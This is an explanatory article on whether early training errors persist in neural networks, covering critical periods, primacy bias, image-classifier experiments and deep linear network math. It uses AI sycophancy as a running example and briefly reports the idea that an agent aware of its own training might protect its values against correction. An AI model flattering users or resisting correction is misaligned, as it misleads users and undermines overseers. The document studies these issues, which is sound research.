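# Critical Learning Periods and Primacy Effects: Do Early Training Errors Persist?

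## What it means for an early training error to persist

The first examples a neural network learns from can influence it out of proportion to their number. A critical period is a stretch of early training in which a temporary defect in the data does harm that later training does not repair. Primacy bias, a closely related idea, is a disproportionate and harmful influence of the first training data on what a network learns afterwards. Researchers have found such effects in image classifiers and in simulated robots. The question matters in practice for language models, the systems behind chat assistants, because developers make mistakes when training them to behave well and usually try to repair those mistakes with more training. Whether the repair succeeds depends on how training works and on what counts as a mistake that has persisted.

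### How training works

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its weights, which start out random. At each step of training a program feeds the network a small batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are far from the desired ones. It then works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and moves each weight a little the other way:

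new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Gradient descent keeps almost no record of earlier batches beyond their effect on the current weights, which are where each new step starts. If the loss had a single lowest point, like the bottom of a bowl, enough steps on the final data would reach it from any starting point. But a large network has many settings of its weights that fit the same data about equally well, so early steps could determine which of them the later steps reach.

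Developers build a language model in stages of very unequal size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for one open model family. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Midtraining continues this on 100 billion tokens selected for code, mathematics and question answering, and a short extra stage gets the model used to long documents. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For the larger Olmo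 3 model, everything before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

The stages are less distinct than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining, so their model was trained on examples of assistant-like behaviour before its training as an assistant began.

### A model that learns to flatter

Suppose a user wants help with an essay and wrongly believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The model drafts two replies, one that goes along with the claim and one that corrects it. The developer pays raters to compare such replies. Like most people, the raters prefer agreement, and they pick the agreeable reply 60 percent of the time.

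Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can amplify raters' preference for this kind of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. The developer first fits a reward model, which gives every reply a score r so that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice. In the most common version, the probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). To use made-up numbers, if raters prefer the agreeable reply 60 percent of the time, its score is about 0.41 higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards high-scoring replies. In the standard idealised solution, each reply's new probability is its old probability times e^(βr), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one, where β sets how hard the training pushes. If β is 5, also a made-up number,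 the gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by about 7.6, and a model that used to agree half the time now agrees 88 percent of the time.

The developer notices the error and supplies corrected data, in which the better reply tells the user they are mistaken. The question is whether the early error persists after this correction.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked sycophancy across 741 checkpoints (saved copies of partly trained models) from 30 open model lineages. They gave the assistant a prewritten verdict on a short moral story, had a user disagree, and measured how much more often the verdict flipped than after a neutral remark. In most lineages, this tendency to yield appeared before post-training. In the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, the extra flip rate rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, just as midtraining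 introduced instruction data. Post-training then moved the average up in some lineages and down in others, by a median of 0.11, but it did determine which questions a model yields on. A developer who blames the raters may therefore be only partly right, because some of the sycophancy may come from training that preceded the data being corrected.

### Four senses of "persist"

The simplest sense is behavioural persistence, where the early error still shows in what the model does after corrective training. If the error is sycophancy, the developer can test for it by giving the corrected model new false claims and counting how often it agrees. This test can mislead, because the model may stop flattering users in the settings the correction covered but continue elsewhere. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which fine-tuning fixes for a misaligned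 model failed to carry over beyond chat-like contexts. Similarly, a model that no longer flatters users in conversation might still approve a bad plan when it works as a coding agent.

An early error can also leave the model less skilled than it would otherwise have been, even after the wrong behaviour goes away. A model rewarded for agreeing with users gains little from checking what they tell it. After correction, it may contradict people freely and still be worse at telling which of their claims are false. The best-known image experiments measured this kind of loss in final skill. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017), networks that started training on blurred pictures ended up less accurate on sharp ones.

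A latent trace is an effect of earlier training that no longer shows in a model's behaviour but changes how the model responds to further training. For example, a model trained to stop flattering might pass every test for flattery, then start flattering again after a customer fine-tunes it on something harmless. A model that had never flattered would not start after the same fine-tuning.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a trace of this kind in refusals of harmful requests, not in flattery. They trained copies of a partly pretrained model with a billion weights on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got text about harmful requests with critiques of unsafe replies. After identical SFT, the two copies were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and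 general capability. Both then went through the same DPO on general preference data, which reduces refusals. The refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the web copy and 24 in the safety copy. Tests of behaviour after SFT would not have predicted this difference. But the trace came from the most recent pretraining data. When the team trained on the safety text earlier and on other text last, the protection did not appear. The experiment shows that latent traces exist in language models, but it gives no evidence that early data has a special effect.

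The last sense is a loss of plasticity, in which the error has damaged the network's ability to learn new things from further training. The usual example comes from *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022), in which agents could not make use of data from which a freshly initialised copy learned well. A flatterer with this problem would be slow to pick up a new language or tool, whether or not it still flattered.

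These outcomes can occur in nearly any combination and are easy to confuse. If a network learns everything less well, it also learns the correction less well, so flattery can remain for reasons that aren't specific to flattery. Teaching the model something unrelated would reveal this. Likewise, a model that loses less refusal under DPO might simply change less under any training. Lu and colleagues also trained both copies by reinforcement learning to find greatest common divisors. The two learned the task equally well, but the safety copy again kept far more of its refusals, so the trace is specific to refusal and plasticity appears intact.

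### Comparing matched runs

A developer can't identify any of the four by testing a single model. If the corrected flatterer still agrees with 15 percent of false claims, a similar model trained without the early error might do the same. The developer needs a matched-run comparison, in which two training runs differ only in an early phase. One run gets the flawed ratings and then the corrected data, the other gets only the corrected data, and the difference at the end is the effect of the early error. Repeating the comparison with several random seeds helps, because two runs on identical data can come out differently by chance.

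Such comparisons often give the two runs different amounts of good data. Suppose a developer trains each run on 100,000 comparisons, and 20,000 of those in one run are flawed. That run sees only 80,000 good comparisons, while the clean run sees 100,000. If the model from the flawed run flatters more at the end, the missing 20,000 might be the whole reason. Achille and colleagues avoided this problem. However long the blur lasted, they then trained the network for another 160 passes through the sharp images, as many as the undamaged network received. The damaged network therefore trained longer in total, but this seems the smaller problem, because any benefit from the extra training would make lasting harm harder to find.

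Later training can also be too short. If the experimenter stops while two runs are still converging, a gap that would have closed looks permanent. It is better to measure the gap several times. If it levels off once both runs have stopped improving, the early phase has had a lasting effect. If it is still narrowing, the early phase has so far only caused a delay. Experiments on language models rarely settle this, because long post-training is expensive and there is no agreed standard for when it is complete. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for instance, compares four models with different pretraining text about AI and identical post-training, which consisted of two passes over 2.15 million conversations, then DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Models pretrained on favourable text about AI remained better aligned than the baselines. The post-training was substantial by research standards, but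 measuring the gap after one fixed recipe does not show how twice as much post-training would change it.

A variant of the design keeps the total content the same and changes only the order. Lu and colleagues did this by swapping the positions of their safety text and a set of filtered web text between two runs. This is the most direct test of path dependence, which means that the final model depends on the order of training as well as on its total content.

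### Where the terms come from

"Critical period" comes from biology. Wiesel and Hubel studied kittens' vision in the 1960s, and later work showed that a kitten with one eye covered from birth sees less sharply with that eye, and that the loss grows the longer the eye stays covered. Children with an uncorrected cataract or squint run a similar risk. Achille and colleagues blurred their images to imitate a cataract. "Primacy" comes from psychology, where studies of human learning had described the lasting influence of first experiences. Nikishin and colleagues explain it with the example of a guitarist who has drilled a passage with bad fingering and returns to that fingering even after a friend has shown him a better way. Both terms were first used for living learners, and whether networks resemble them in the relevant way is a matter for experiment.

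### Anchoring

Some behaviour persists because developers deliberately preserve it. Anchoring, for example, constrains a model to stay close to an earlier version of itself during further training. If an anchored model keeps an early habit, good or bad, that is mainly evidence of the anchor's effect. The more worrying possibility is that a mistake in a model's first alignment training might become entrenched even though nobody tried to preserve it.

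Amaral and Aschheim (2025), in *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, make nearly the same distinction between engineered and spontaneous lock-in of a model's character. All their evidence concerns engineered lock-in, and spontaneous lock-in remains a conjecture. They fine-tuned four small models to act as a cautious scientist and tracked how steady each model's refusals stayed under prompts meant to sway it. In one model, this steadiness rose from about 47 to 64 percent within 20 steps, then drifted back towards its old level by step 75.

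Unfortunately for anyone who wants to study the unanchored case, the usual methods of post-training have an anchor inside them. The RLHF objective that Shapira and colleagues analyse maximises reward minus a penalty on the model's distance from a fixed reference model. (The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence the common name "KL penalty".) This is why the old probability appears in their formula. DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss for a prompt with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻ contains a reference as well:

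loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] )

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), π is the model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen copy, normally of the model at the start of DPO. Training rewards the model for shifting its preference relative to that copy, and β controls how far it can move away. In this formula a larger β keeps the model closer to the copy, which is the reverse of the convention above.

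In the flattery example, the developer's new raters prefer the frank reply 60 percent of the time, and the push is as strong as before, so the odds of agreeing shrink by a factor of 7.6. If the anchor is a frozen copy of the flattering model, which agreed 88 percent of the time, the corrected model ends at 50 percent. A model that never went through the flawed phase, anchored to its own starting point of 50 percent, ends at 12 percent. More training does not close the gap, because the formula already describes the end state. But if the developer anchors the correction to the original model from before the flawed phase, both runs end at 12 percent. In the idealised case, the early error therefore persists only because of the anchor. Real networks may depart from the ideal, and any persistence that the anchor does not cause has to come from those departures: training that stops early, replies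 the model never tries, or weight settings that gradient descent cannot easily leave.

Few experiments on language models avoid this problem. In the study by Lu and colleagues, both DPO and reinforcement learning included a penalty that pulled each copy back towards the state it was in after SFT. Some developers drop this penalty from reinforcement learning when a program can check the answers. SFT has no such penalty, but its small learning rates and short runs also keep a model near its starting point.

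### High and low path dependence

Writers on AI alignment disagree about whether early training errors will persist. Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger set out the two positions in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). If path dependence is high, what a network learns early shapes what it can become, and training runs that take different routes can produce very different models. If path dependence is low, similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution regardless of what happens along the way. Early mistakes are dangerous in the first case and mostly harmless in the second. High path dependence would also preserve early successes, so a developer who gets the first stage right could expect it to stay right.

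As evidence of high path dependence, Hubinger cites experiments in which researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data. Some of the resulting models generalised to new tests almost identically, while others generalised quite differently. Reinforcement learning is also notorious for varying between runs, and one run can succeed while another with the same set-up learns nothing.

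Shard theory, a research programme that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started, offers reasons why early values in particular should last. It describes an agent's values as "shards", computations that past rewards have strengthened and that become active in particular situations. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner imagines an agent that receives reward near diamonds. Once a diamond-seeking shard reliably earns the reward, rival motives add nothing, so the gradient does little to strengthen them and they never grow. In *Shard Theory* (2022), David Udell adds that values steer an agent towards some experiences and away from others, and so influence which values later rewards strengthen. His example is a person who turns down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more selfish there. Turner also expects that an agent clever enough to understand its own training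 would deliberately protect its values.

How far this applies to flattery depends largely on how many clear cases of users being wrong the developer includes in the corrected data. In Turner's account, an early value keeps rival values from gaining strength only as long as it keeps earning reward. Corrected data stops rewarding agreement when the user is wrong but still rewards it when the user is right, which may be most of the time. Turner expects occasional mistaken rewards to leave only weak side motives. Udell's argument requires a learner that influences its own training data. SFT on a fixed set of answers gives the model no such influence, but in reinforcement learning, a model that agrees 99 times in 100 rarely produces the frank reply that the new reward would strengthen. If shard theory is right about persistence, early errors should persist more in reinforcement learning than in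 SFT.

As evidence for low path dependence, Hubinger points to grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic does badly on new problems for a very long time and then settles on the exact algorithm, so its earlier errors make no difference to the result. He also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared how often gradient descent arrives at a given solution with how often random weights that fit the data would produce it. The two frequencies were similar, which suggests that the path taken in training hardly mattered. More recently, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) has argued that training can pass through abrupt transitions that change a policy's underlying algorithm. In its example, an agent is meant to find a piece of cheese. The policy at an early checkpoint would have counted as misaligned, but further training replaced it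 with a different one. Hubinger leaned "a little bit" towards low path dependence, but he thought both possibilities were still very much alive and allowed for a continuum between them.

Much of this evidence concerns chance variation, but an early training error is not a chance event. Even if nearly every random start led to the same final model, a hundred steps of deliberately skewed data could still produce a different one, because such data can push training towards an outcome that random variation would almost never reach. The BERT results show that small chance differences affect the outcome, but they don't show that early data matters more than late data.

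Huang and Cai's checkpoints provide more direct evidence on persistence, but it is mixed. For six released models that shared a base with others, they tried to predict which moral questions the final model would yield on when a user disagreed. After they accounted for how a model answers without pressure, predicting from the base model removed at most 15 percent of the remaining error, while predicting from the model's own DPO checkpoint removed between 85 and 98 percent. So pretraining had little effect on the pattern, while post-training produced one that barely changed during the remaining reinforcement learning. None of that later training was meant to correct the pattern, though, so the results don't show whether it would survive an attempt to remove it.

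## Image networks trained on defective data early on

In experiments on image classifiers, the experimenter damages the training pictures for a while, then restores them and keeps training. The training that Huang and Cai tracked had no such deliberate correction.

### Blurred pictures, then sharp ones

In their 2017 cataract experiment, Achille and colleagues trained a small network to classify photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes such as ship, frog and truck, each 32 by 32 pixels. They blurred every picture by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again, which left smears of colour and a rough outline. The network trained on the blurred pictures for t₀ epochs (passes through the training set), then on the sharp originals for 160 epochs. Only t₀ differed between runs.

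When the blur continued past the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error rate was much higher than that of a network trained without blur, up to three times as high. Accuracy fell gradually as the blur lasted longer.

In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs and only its starting point varied. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, in the middle of the period when a network trained on sharp images improves fastest, and little or none when it began late. So the first images were not the most influential. A blur that starts immediately ends by epoch 40, when the network can still largely recover, whereas one that starts at epoch 30 lasts until epoch 70.

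### Which defects do lasting harm

Other defects did no lasting harm. Achille and colleagues turned all the early pictures upside down in some runs and shuffled the class names in others, so that every cat might be labeled "truck". Once the team corrected the data, these networks quickly returned to normal accuracy, however long the defect had lasted.

The team also replaced each picture with random noise, so that the network could only memorise which pattern went with which label. This did lasting harm, but clearly less than blur. Their explanation is that the network learns nothing about photographs from noise, whereas it wrongly learns from blurred pictures that photographs have no fine detail.

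Learning something false early on isn't enough to cause lasting damage, since a network trained on shuffled labels learned to call cats trucks and still recovered. Recovery seems to depend on which parts of the network have to change. A deep network computes its answer in layers, each working on the output of the one below, and the lowest layers of an image network pick out edges and textures. Telling cats from ships takes the same edges and textures whatever the classes are called, so correcting the names only requires changing the last layer. Blurred images, however, lack the fine detail that the lowest layers would otherwise learn to detect. Many first-layer filters in an undamaged network responded to fine detail, but the filters stayed smooth in a network that got sharp pictures only after the critical period.

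When raters reward a chat assistant for agreement, their ratings are closer to blur than to shuffled labels, even though the text itself is intact. Such raters treat true and false claims alike, whereas shuffling the labels keeps all ten classes apart. The comparison to blur does not hold if pretraining has already taught the model to tell true claims from false ones.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, independently repeated the main experiment, found the same drop in accuracy, and then tried 17 kinds of damage at medium strength. Changes in brightness or saturation did no measurable harm. Fog, snow and ordinary blur lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, while pixelation, JPEG compression and a glass-like distortion lowered it by more. Stronger damage generally did more harm. But of three corruptions compared closely, added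 noise was the most harmful at medium strength and the least harmful at extreme strength, which fits the idea that a network can't learn much that is false from a picture with almost nothing left in it.

Pawlak also tried damaging the images of only some classes. Overall accuracy could stay high after the correction, so checking it alone could easily miss the remaining errors, which were concentrated around the affected classes. When half the classes had been damaged, the network later confused images from one half with images from the other, but did not confuse the always-clean classes with each other. Perhaps the network had used the damage as a clue to which half an image belonged to.

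### Depth, optimizers and the learning rate

Achille and colleagues also varied the network, the data and the training method to see what the effect depends on. The effect was larger in deeper networks. The critical period was even sharper in ResNet-18, whose shortcut connections carry gradients easily to the lower layers, so the cause is not that gradients fade on their way down. The effect also appeared in a plainer network trained on handwritten digits, and with Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients. Without weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, the critical period was shorter and sharper. Increasing weight decay made the period longer, until the network stopped training properly.

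The learning rate is harder to rule out. In the main experiment it started at 0.05 and shrank by 3 percent every epoch, so the first 40 epochs account for about 70 percent of the learning rate summed over the whole run. When sharp pictures are introduced after 100 epochs, the rate is about a twentieth of its original value. Under such a schedule, early data would have more influence even if nothing else about early training were special. The team repeated the experiment with a fixed rate of 0.001. The same pattern appeared on a longer time scale, and they concluded that the shrinking rate could not explain it.

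But when Pawlak reset the learning rate to its initial 0.1 as the clean pictures arrived, the gap to the undamaged network almost closed. Higher restart rates gave better recoveries. When the defect ended at epoch 20 or 40, restarting at 0.001 left a wider gap than the usual schedule did, because the usual rate was still higher at that point. Achille and colleagues had also fixed the rate at 0.001, a fiftieth of their normal starting rate, for their check. Their check shows that early damage can last without a shrinking rate, but the rate may have been too low throughout for the network to recover.

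These networks can therefore recover from most of the early damage if the later training steps are large, but the damage lasts if the steps are small. Large steps can also overwrite what the network has learned correctly, which is a much more serious problem for a language model after months of pretraining than for a classifier that takes an hour to retrain. Post-training uses small learning rates, which are closer to the conditions under which the damage lasted.

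### Fisher information as a measure of plasticity

To find out what changes inside the network when the critical period ends, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly its outputs depend on its weights. Their measure is the trace of the Fisher information matrix:

tr(F) = E ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

Here p(y|x) is the probability the network gives to label y for picture x, and ∇ is the gradient, this time of the logarithm of that probability rather than of the loss. The formula squares the gradient's entries, one for each weight, adds them up, and averages the result (the E) over the training pictures, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. A high value means that small changes to the weights alter the network's answers a lot. Changing or removing a weight with low Fisher information would have little effect. The measure also approximates the curvature of the loss, so a high value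 means that the network is in a steep-sided part of the loss surface.

In an undamaged network, tr(F) rose steeply during the first epochs and then fell, even though accuracy was still rising slowly. The team describes this as memorisation followed by forgetting, in which the network discards redundant connections. They compare it to the growth and later pruning of synapses in a young brain.

tr(F) may have fallen simply because the network became confident about its training pictures, whether or not it discarded anything. Suppose a network with a single weight w chooses between two labels and gives one of them the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−wx). tr(F) is then x²p(1 − p). With x = 1, this is 0.25 when the network gives both labels equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one of them 99 percent.

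In the undamaged network, the middle layers had most of the Fisher information. With blur until epoch 100, the top layers' share grew, presumably because only the overall look of a picture survives blurring, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped after the pictures became sharp. When the blur ended earlier, the balance shifted part of the way back. Training on upside-down pictures did not change the balance. Noise shifted it towards the lower layers, and the team suggests this may be why networks recover from noise more easily. They call the ability to redistribute information between layers "information plasticity" and propose that the critical period ends when the network loses it.

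They also explain this geometrically. In their account, the network passes through narrow, highly curved bottlenecks in the loss early in training, then enters a wide valley. If the data change after that, the network is trapped in that valley. They prefer this to the simpler explanation that blur pulls the network towards one bad solution. If that were the case, each network would either fall into that solution or escape it, and accuracy would not decline gradually as the period of training on blurred images got longer.

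The main support for this account is a correlation between tr(F) and sensitivity to a temporary blur, which rise and fall roughly together. Both curves have a single hump early in training, as many other quantities might, and the team matched one to the other using an exponential formula with three adjustable constants. They did not change tr(F) directly to test whether the critical period moved with it.

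### Leaving out regularization early on

Early training can also go wrong because something useful is missing. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tested this with weight decay and data augmentation, two common forms of regularization, which helps a network do well on pictures it has not seen. They trained networks for 200 epochs and switched one or the other on or off during training. The data augmentation consisted of random crops and mirror images of the training pictures.

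Switching regularization off after about 100 epochs did not reduce accuracy. Leaving out weight decay for the first 50 epochs and using it for the rest raised ResNet-18's error from 5 to 7 percent. Applying weight decay for just 50 epochs added 1.92 percentage points of accuracy when it began at the start of training, 1.39 when it began at epoch 25 and only 0.24 when it began at epoch 50. Data augmentation was much less sensitive to timing, so even within one experiment the critical period depends on which form of regularization is missing.

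When Golatkar and colleagues switched weight decay on or off late in training, the weights moved a considerable distance, but accuracy hardly changed. The network was therefore not trapped at one point, but seems to have reached a region with many similarly good or similarly bad solutions, depending on how training began. The learning rate could again be part of the explanation, because it shrank during training in all the informative runs. A test with a constant rate was inconclusive because the network's error was almost twice as high as usual.

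The same experiments make tr(F) hard to interpret as a sign of damage. Its peak value correlated strongly with final accuracy (0.92), while its value at the end of training correlated only weakly (0.29). Weight decay raised the peak and improved the network, but in the blur experiments the damaged networks had the higher tr(F). Golatkar and colleagues suggest that too much or too little curvature may be harmful.

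In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether early curvature affects the outcome, which they noted earlier work had not done. They trained several image networks with a learning rate 10 to 30 times too small. This lowered accuracy by up to nine percentage points, and tr(F) rose sharply early in training. When they added a penalty that kept tr(F) down, the loss in accuracy disappeared. The penalty was much less effective if it started late.

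Jastrzębski and colleagues also trained two networks for 20 epochs, one with stronger regularization than the other, and then continued each from eight random seeds under identical settings. The runs with high early tr(F) always ended in more sharply curved regions of the loss. This is good evidence that early curvature has lasting effects. But they never gave their networks blurred pictures, so it is still unknown whether tr(F) controls recovery from bad data.

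### Finding the epoch at which the period ends

In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal, measurable during training, that the critical early epochs were over, so that they could save computing time. They showed a network each CIFAR-10 picture three times per epoch, with different random changes each time, and later cut this to once. To find the best epoch for the cut, they tried every possible one, which took 200 complete training runs. They chose epoch 24. Cutting back after epoch 60 gave slightly better networks, but they judged the improvement too small to justify the extra computing time.

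Their chosen signal is the cosine distance between the weights and their random starting values, which measures how far the weights have turned. This distance grows quickly at first and then levels off. They plot it with both axes rescaled to the same length and count the critical period as over when the slope across five epochs falls below 45 degrees, which also happened at epoch 24. The agreement is less impressive because the team picked the 45-degree threshold after looking at their initial experiments. Still, the rule saved up to 60 percent of training time in other networks, usually with little loss of accuracy, though one network lost 2.4 points on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset.

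Fukase and colleagues use "critical period" in a different sense. They identified when extra variety in the data stops being worthwhile, which is weak evidence of when a network can no longer recover from defective data.

They also found that using the full dataset late in training can improve accuracy. After the critical period, they trained on a random 1 percent of the images in each epoch. In some runs, they brought the full dataset back for only the last epoch, which raised accuracy by up to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 11 points on CIFAR-100.

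### Combining two sources

Some skills require combining two sources of information, as depth perception combines the views from two eyes. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) cut CIFAR-10 images down the middle and fed each half into its own lower layers, which merged higher in the network. They blurred the right half for the first epochs, then trained for 180 more with both halves sharp.

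Longer blur led to lower final accuracy, but the drop was moderate. The change inside the network was much larger. To measure it, the team held one half of the picture fixed, varied the other, and recorded how much each unit in the last layer before the classification responded. If V_right and V_left are the variances from changing each half, a unit's score is

(V_right − V_left) / (V_right + V_left)

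A score of 0 means the unit responds equally to both halves, and −1 means it responds only to the left. After normal training, the scores clustered around 0. After a long blur, they clustered near −1, so the network hardly used the right half even though that half had been sharp for 180 epochs. Accuracy understates this damage because the left half alone is enough to classify most pictures.

This can also happen when both halves are sharp. In another experiment, the halves came from different pictures, and the network had to name one of the two, chosen at random. Once the halves matched again, most units responded to only one half and few to both, so the network had learned to use each source but not to combine them.

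Kleinman and colleagues also trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) on a larger task, recognising which of 400 human actions appeared in two frames of a video. For 20 of the 120 epochs, the two frames came from unrelated videos. This lowered final accuracy by up to 20 percent, depending on when it happened. All the networks trained with this defect had 20 fewer good epochs than the undamaged one, so the lost training can't explain why the timing mattered.

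The critical period disappeared when the team changed the network's training task. They hid three-quarters of each pair of frames, trained the transformer to fill in the missing parts, and then fine-tuned it on action labels. Showing it unrelated frames for 200 of the 800 epochs in the first stage did little harm, regardless of when those epochs came. The team's explanation is that the two sources compete when the network only has to produce a label, and whichever is ahead early on suppresses the other, whereas filling in missing parts encourages the network to use both. Deep linear networks, a simplified kind, show similar competition but eventually recover. Language models also start out by predicting withheld content, so experiments on classifiers may overstate how vulnerable language models are to defective early data.

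### When a degraded start helps

Training a network on blurred images early on can have a lasting benefit. Newborn babies see poorly, and some researchers think this teaches them to recognise things by their overall shape. Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, trained networks on strongly blurred images for 13 epochs, less blurred images for 27 and mostly sharp ones for the remaining 160. ResNet-18's error on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 5.2 to 6.9 percent, but its error on images corrupted by noise, snow and other effects fell from 25.0 to 18.8 percent.

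Raj and Gandhi present this as a challenge to the idea of critical periods, but they agree that early blur reduces accuracy on clean pictures somewhat. They mainly argue that this loss can be worth accepting. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from blurring early. Their method keeps about a fifth of the pictures blurred to the end of training, and they got over 90 percent of the improvement by blurring a fifth of the pictures throughout. They also report that switching abruptly to only sharp pictures after 20 epochs of blur left an error of 20 percent on clean pictures, far worse than the other blur experiments would suggest. They attribute this to the network forgetting what it had learned from the blurred pictures, which does not obviously explain why it would do badly on sharp ones.

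*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer effect of timing in a larger experiment. The team trained networks on 1.5 million pictures whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved gradually, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. They then tested the networks on pictures with conflicting cues, such as an aeroplane with the skin of an elephant. An ordinary network went by shape in 34 percent of its shape-or-texture decisions. One version of the gradual training raised this to 70 percent and improved accuracy on normal pictures from 63 to 65 percent. In a control with another version, the team used the same levels of degradation in random order, and the preference for shape was weaker, so the order of training mattered as well as its content. Most of the effect came from the gradual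 increase in contrast, and blur contributed little.

### The scale of the evidence

Most of these experiments are very small by current standards. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while the smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion. Training also goes through the classifiers' 50,000 pictures hundreds of times, but through most of a language model's pretraining text only once or a few times. An early phase of 40 epochs therefore has no direct equivalent in language model pretraining.

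Fine-tuning is easier to compare, because it also repeats a limited dataset. In *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Liu and Gurevych (2024) fine-tuned pretrained image and text transformers, training only the top layers at first and then gradually unfreezing the lower ones. With the right timing, this improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures by up to 4.3 percentage points. For the text model, which they fine-tuned in English and tested in other languages, scores rose by about 2 points. Keeping the lower layers frozen too long made results worse. The first part of fine-tuning can therefore affect the final model even after extensive pretraining. But the experiment varied which weights could change while the data stayed the same, so it does not show that early bad examples would have a similar effect.

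## Mathematical models of why early learning lasts

The lasting damage from early deficits in the image experiments could have several causes, including a learning rate that shrinks during training and units that stop responding. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) removed both causes by studying a network simple enough to describe with a few equations. A temporary deficit still had lasting effects, so neither is necessary for lasting damage.

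### Deep linear networks

Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function to every result. The most common such function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. A deep linear network leaves this function out, so with D layers its output for an input x is

y = W_D ⋯ W_2 W_1 x

The weight matrices of a deep linear network multiply into a single matrix, so the network can't compute anything a single layer couldn't. It learns differently, though, because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights of all the others. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out exactly how such networks change during training, given suitable starting weights. Linear units can't get stuck the way a ReLU does when it outputs zero for every input and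 so receives no gradient. Kleinman and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant.

Under the right conditions, the task splits into separate features, each linking an input pattern to an output pattern. Each feature has a target strength S (a singular value), and the network learns the strongest features first.

### Two pathways and one feature

The model has two pathways, A and B, which both receive the input and whose outputs add up, a little like two eyes. Let a and b be the strengths with which they carry one feature. The error still unexplained is E = S − a − b, and under gradient descent with very small steps every weight changes at the rate

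(product of the other weights in its pathway) × E

Suppose the D weights in a pathway start out equal, which researchers call balanced. They then receive equal updates and keep a common value w, so a = w^D and each weight grows at the rate w^(D−1)E. A small change in one weight changes the product by w^(D−1) times as much. Adding up the contributions of all D weights gives

da/dt = D × w^(D−1) × w^(D−1)E = D a^(2−2/D) E

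The same formula holds for b. Suppose the target strength is 10 and both pathways start at 0.01. If nothing interferes, they grow equally and each reaches 5. If an experimenter instead freezes B's weights until A reaches 9, the error has fallen from 9.98 to 0.99 by the time B can learn again.

At depth 2, the formula becomes da/dt = 2aE and db/dt = 2bE. Both pathways grow by the same percentage at every moment, so the ratio between them stays at 900 to 1. Each can grow by only about 11 percent before the two add up to 10, which takes B from 0.01 to 0.0111.

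At depth 3, each weight w grows at the rate w²E, so 1/w falls at the rate E in both pathways. When B starts learning again, each of A's weights is the cube root of 9, which makes 1/w equal to 0.481. It falls to 0.464 as A's strength approaches 10. In B, 1/w falls by the same amount, from 4.642 to 4.625, so B's strength ends at (1/4.625)³, or 0.0101.

The same calculation gives B's final strength for shorter freezes and for a single layer:

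| A's strength when B resumes learning | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (no freeze) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 4.995 | 3.33 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.099 | 0.014 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

At depth 1, the pathways learn equally fast, so B makes up half of the error that remains when its freeze ends. B ends up weak after a long freeze only because little error remains by then. In deeper networks, the stronger pathway also learns faster, which turns a small lead into a large one. At depth 3, B ends with about 3 percent of the feature even if it resumes learning when A has only doubled and carries 0.2 percent of the target. Uneven starting weights can have a similar effect without any freeze, according to *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025).

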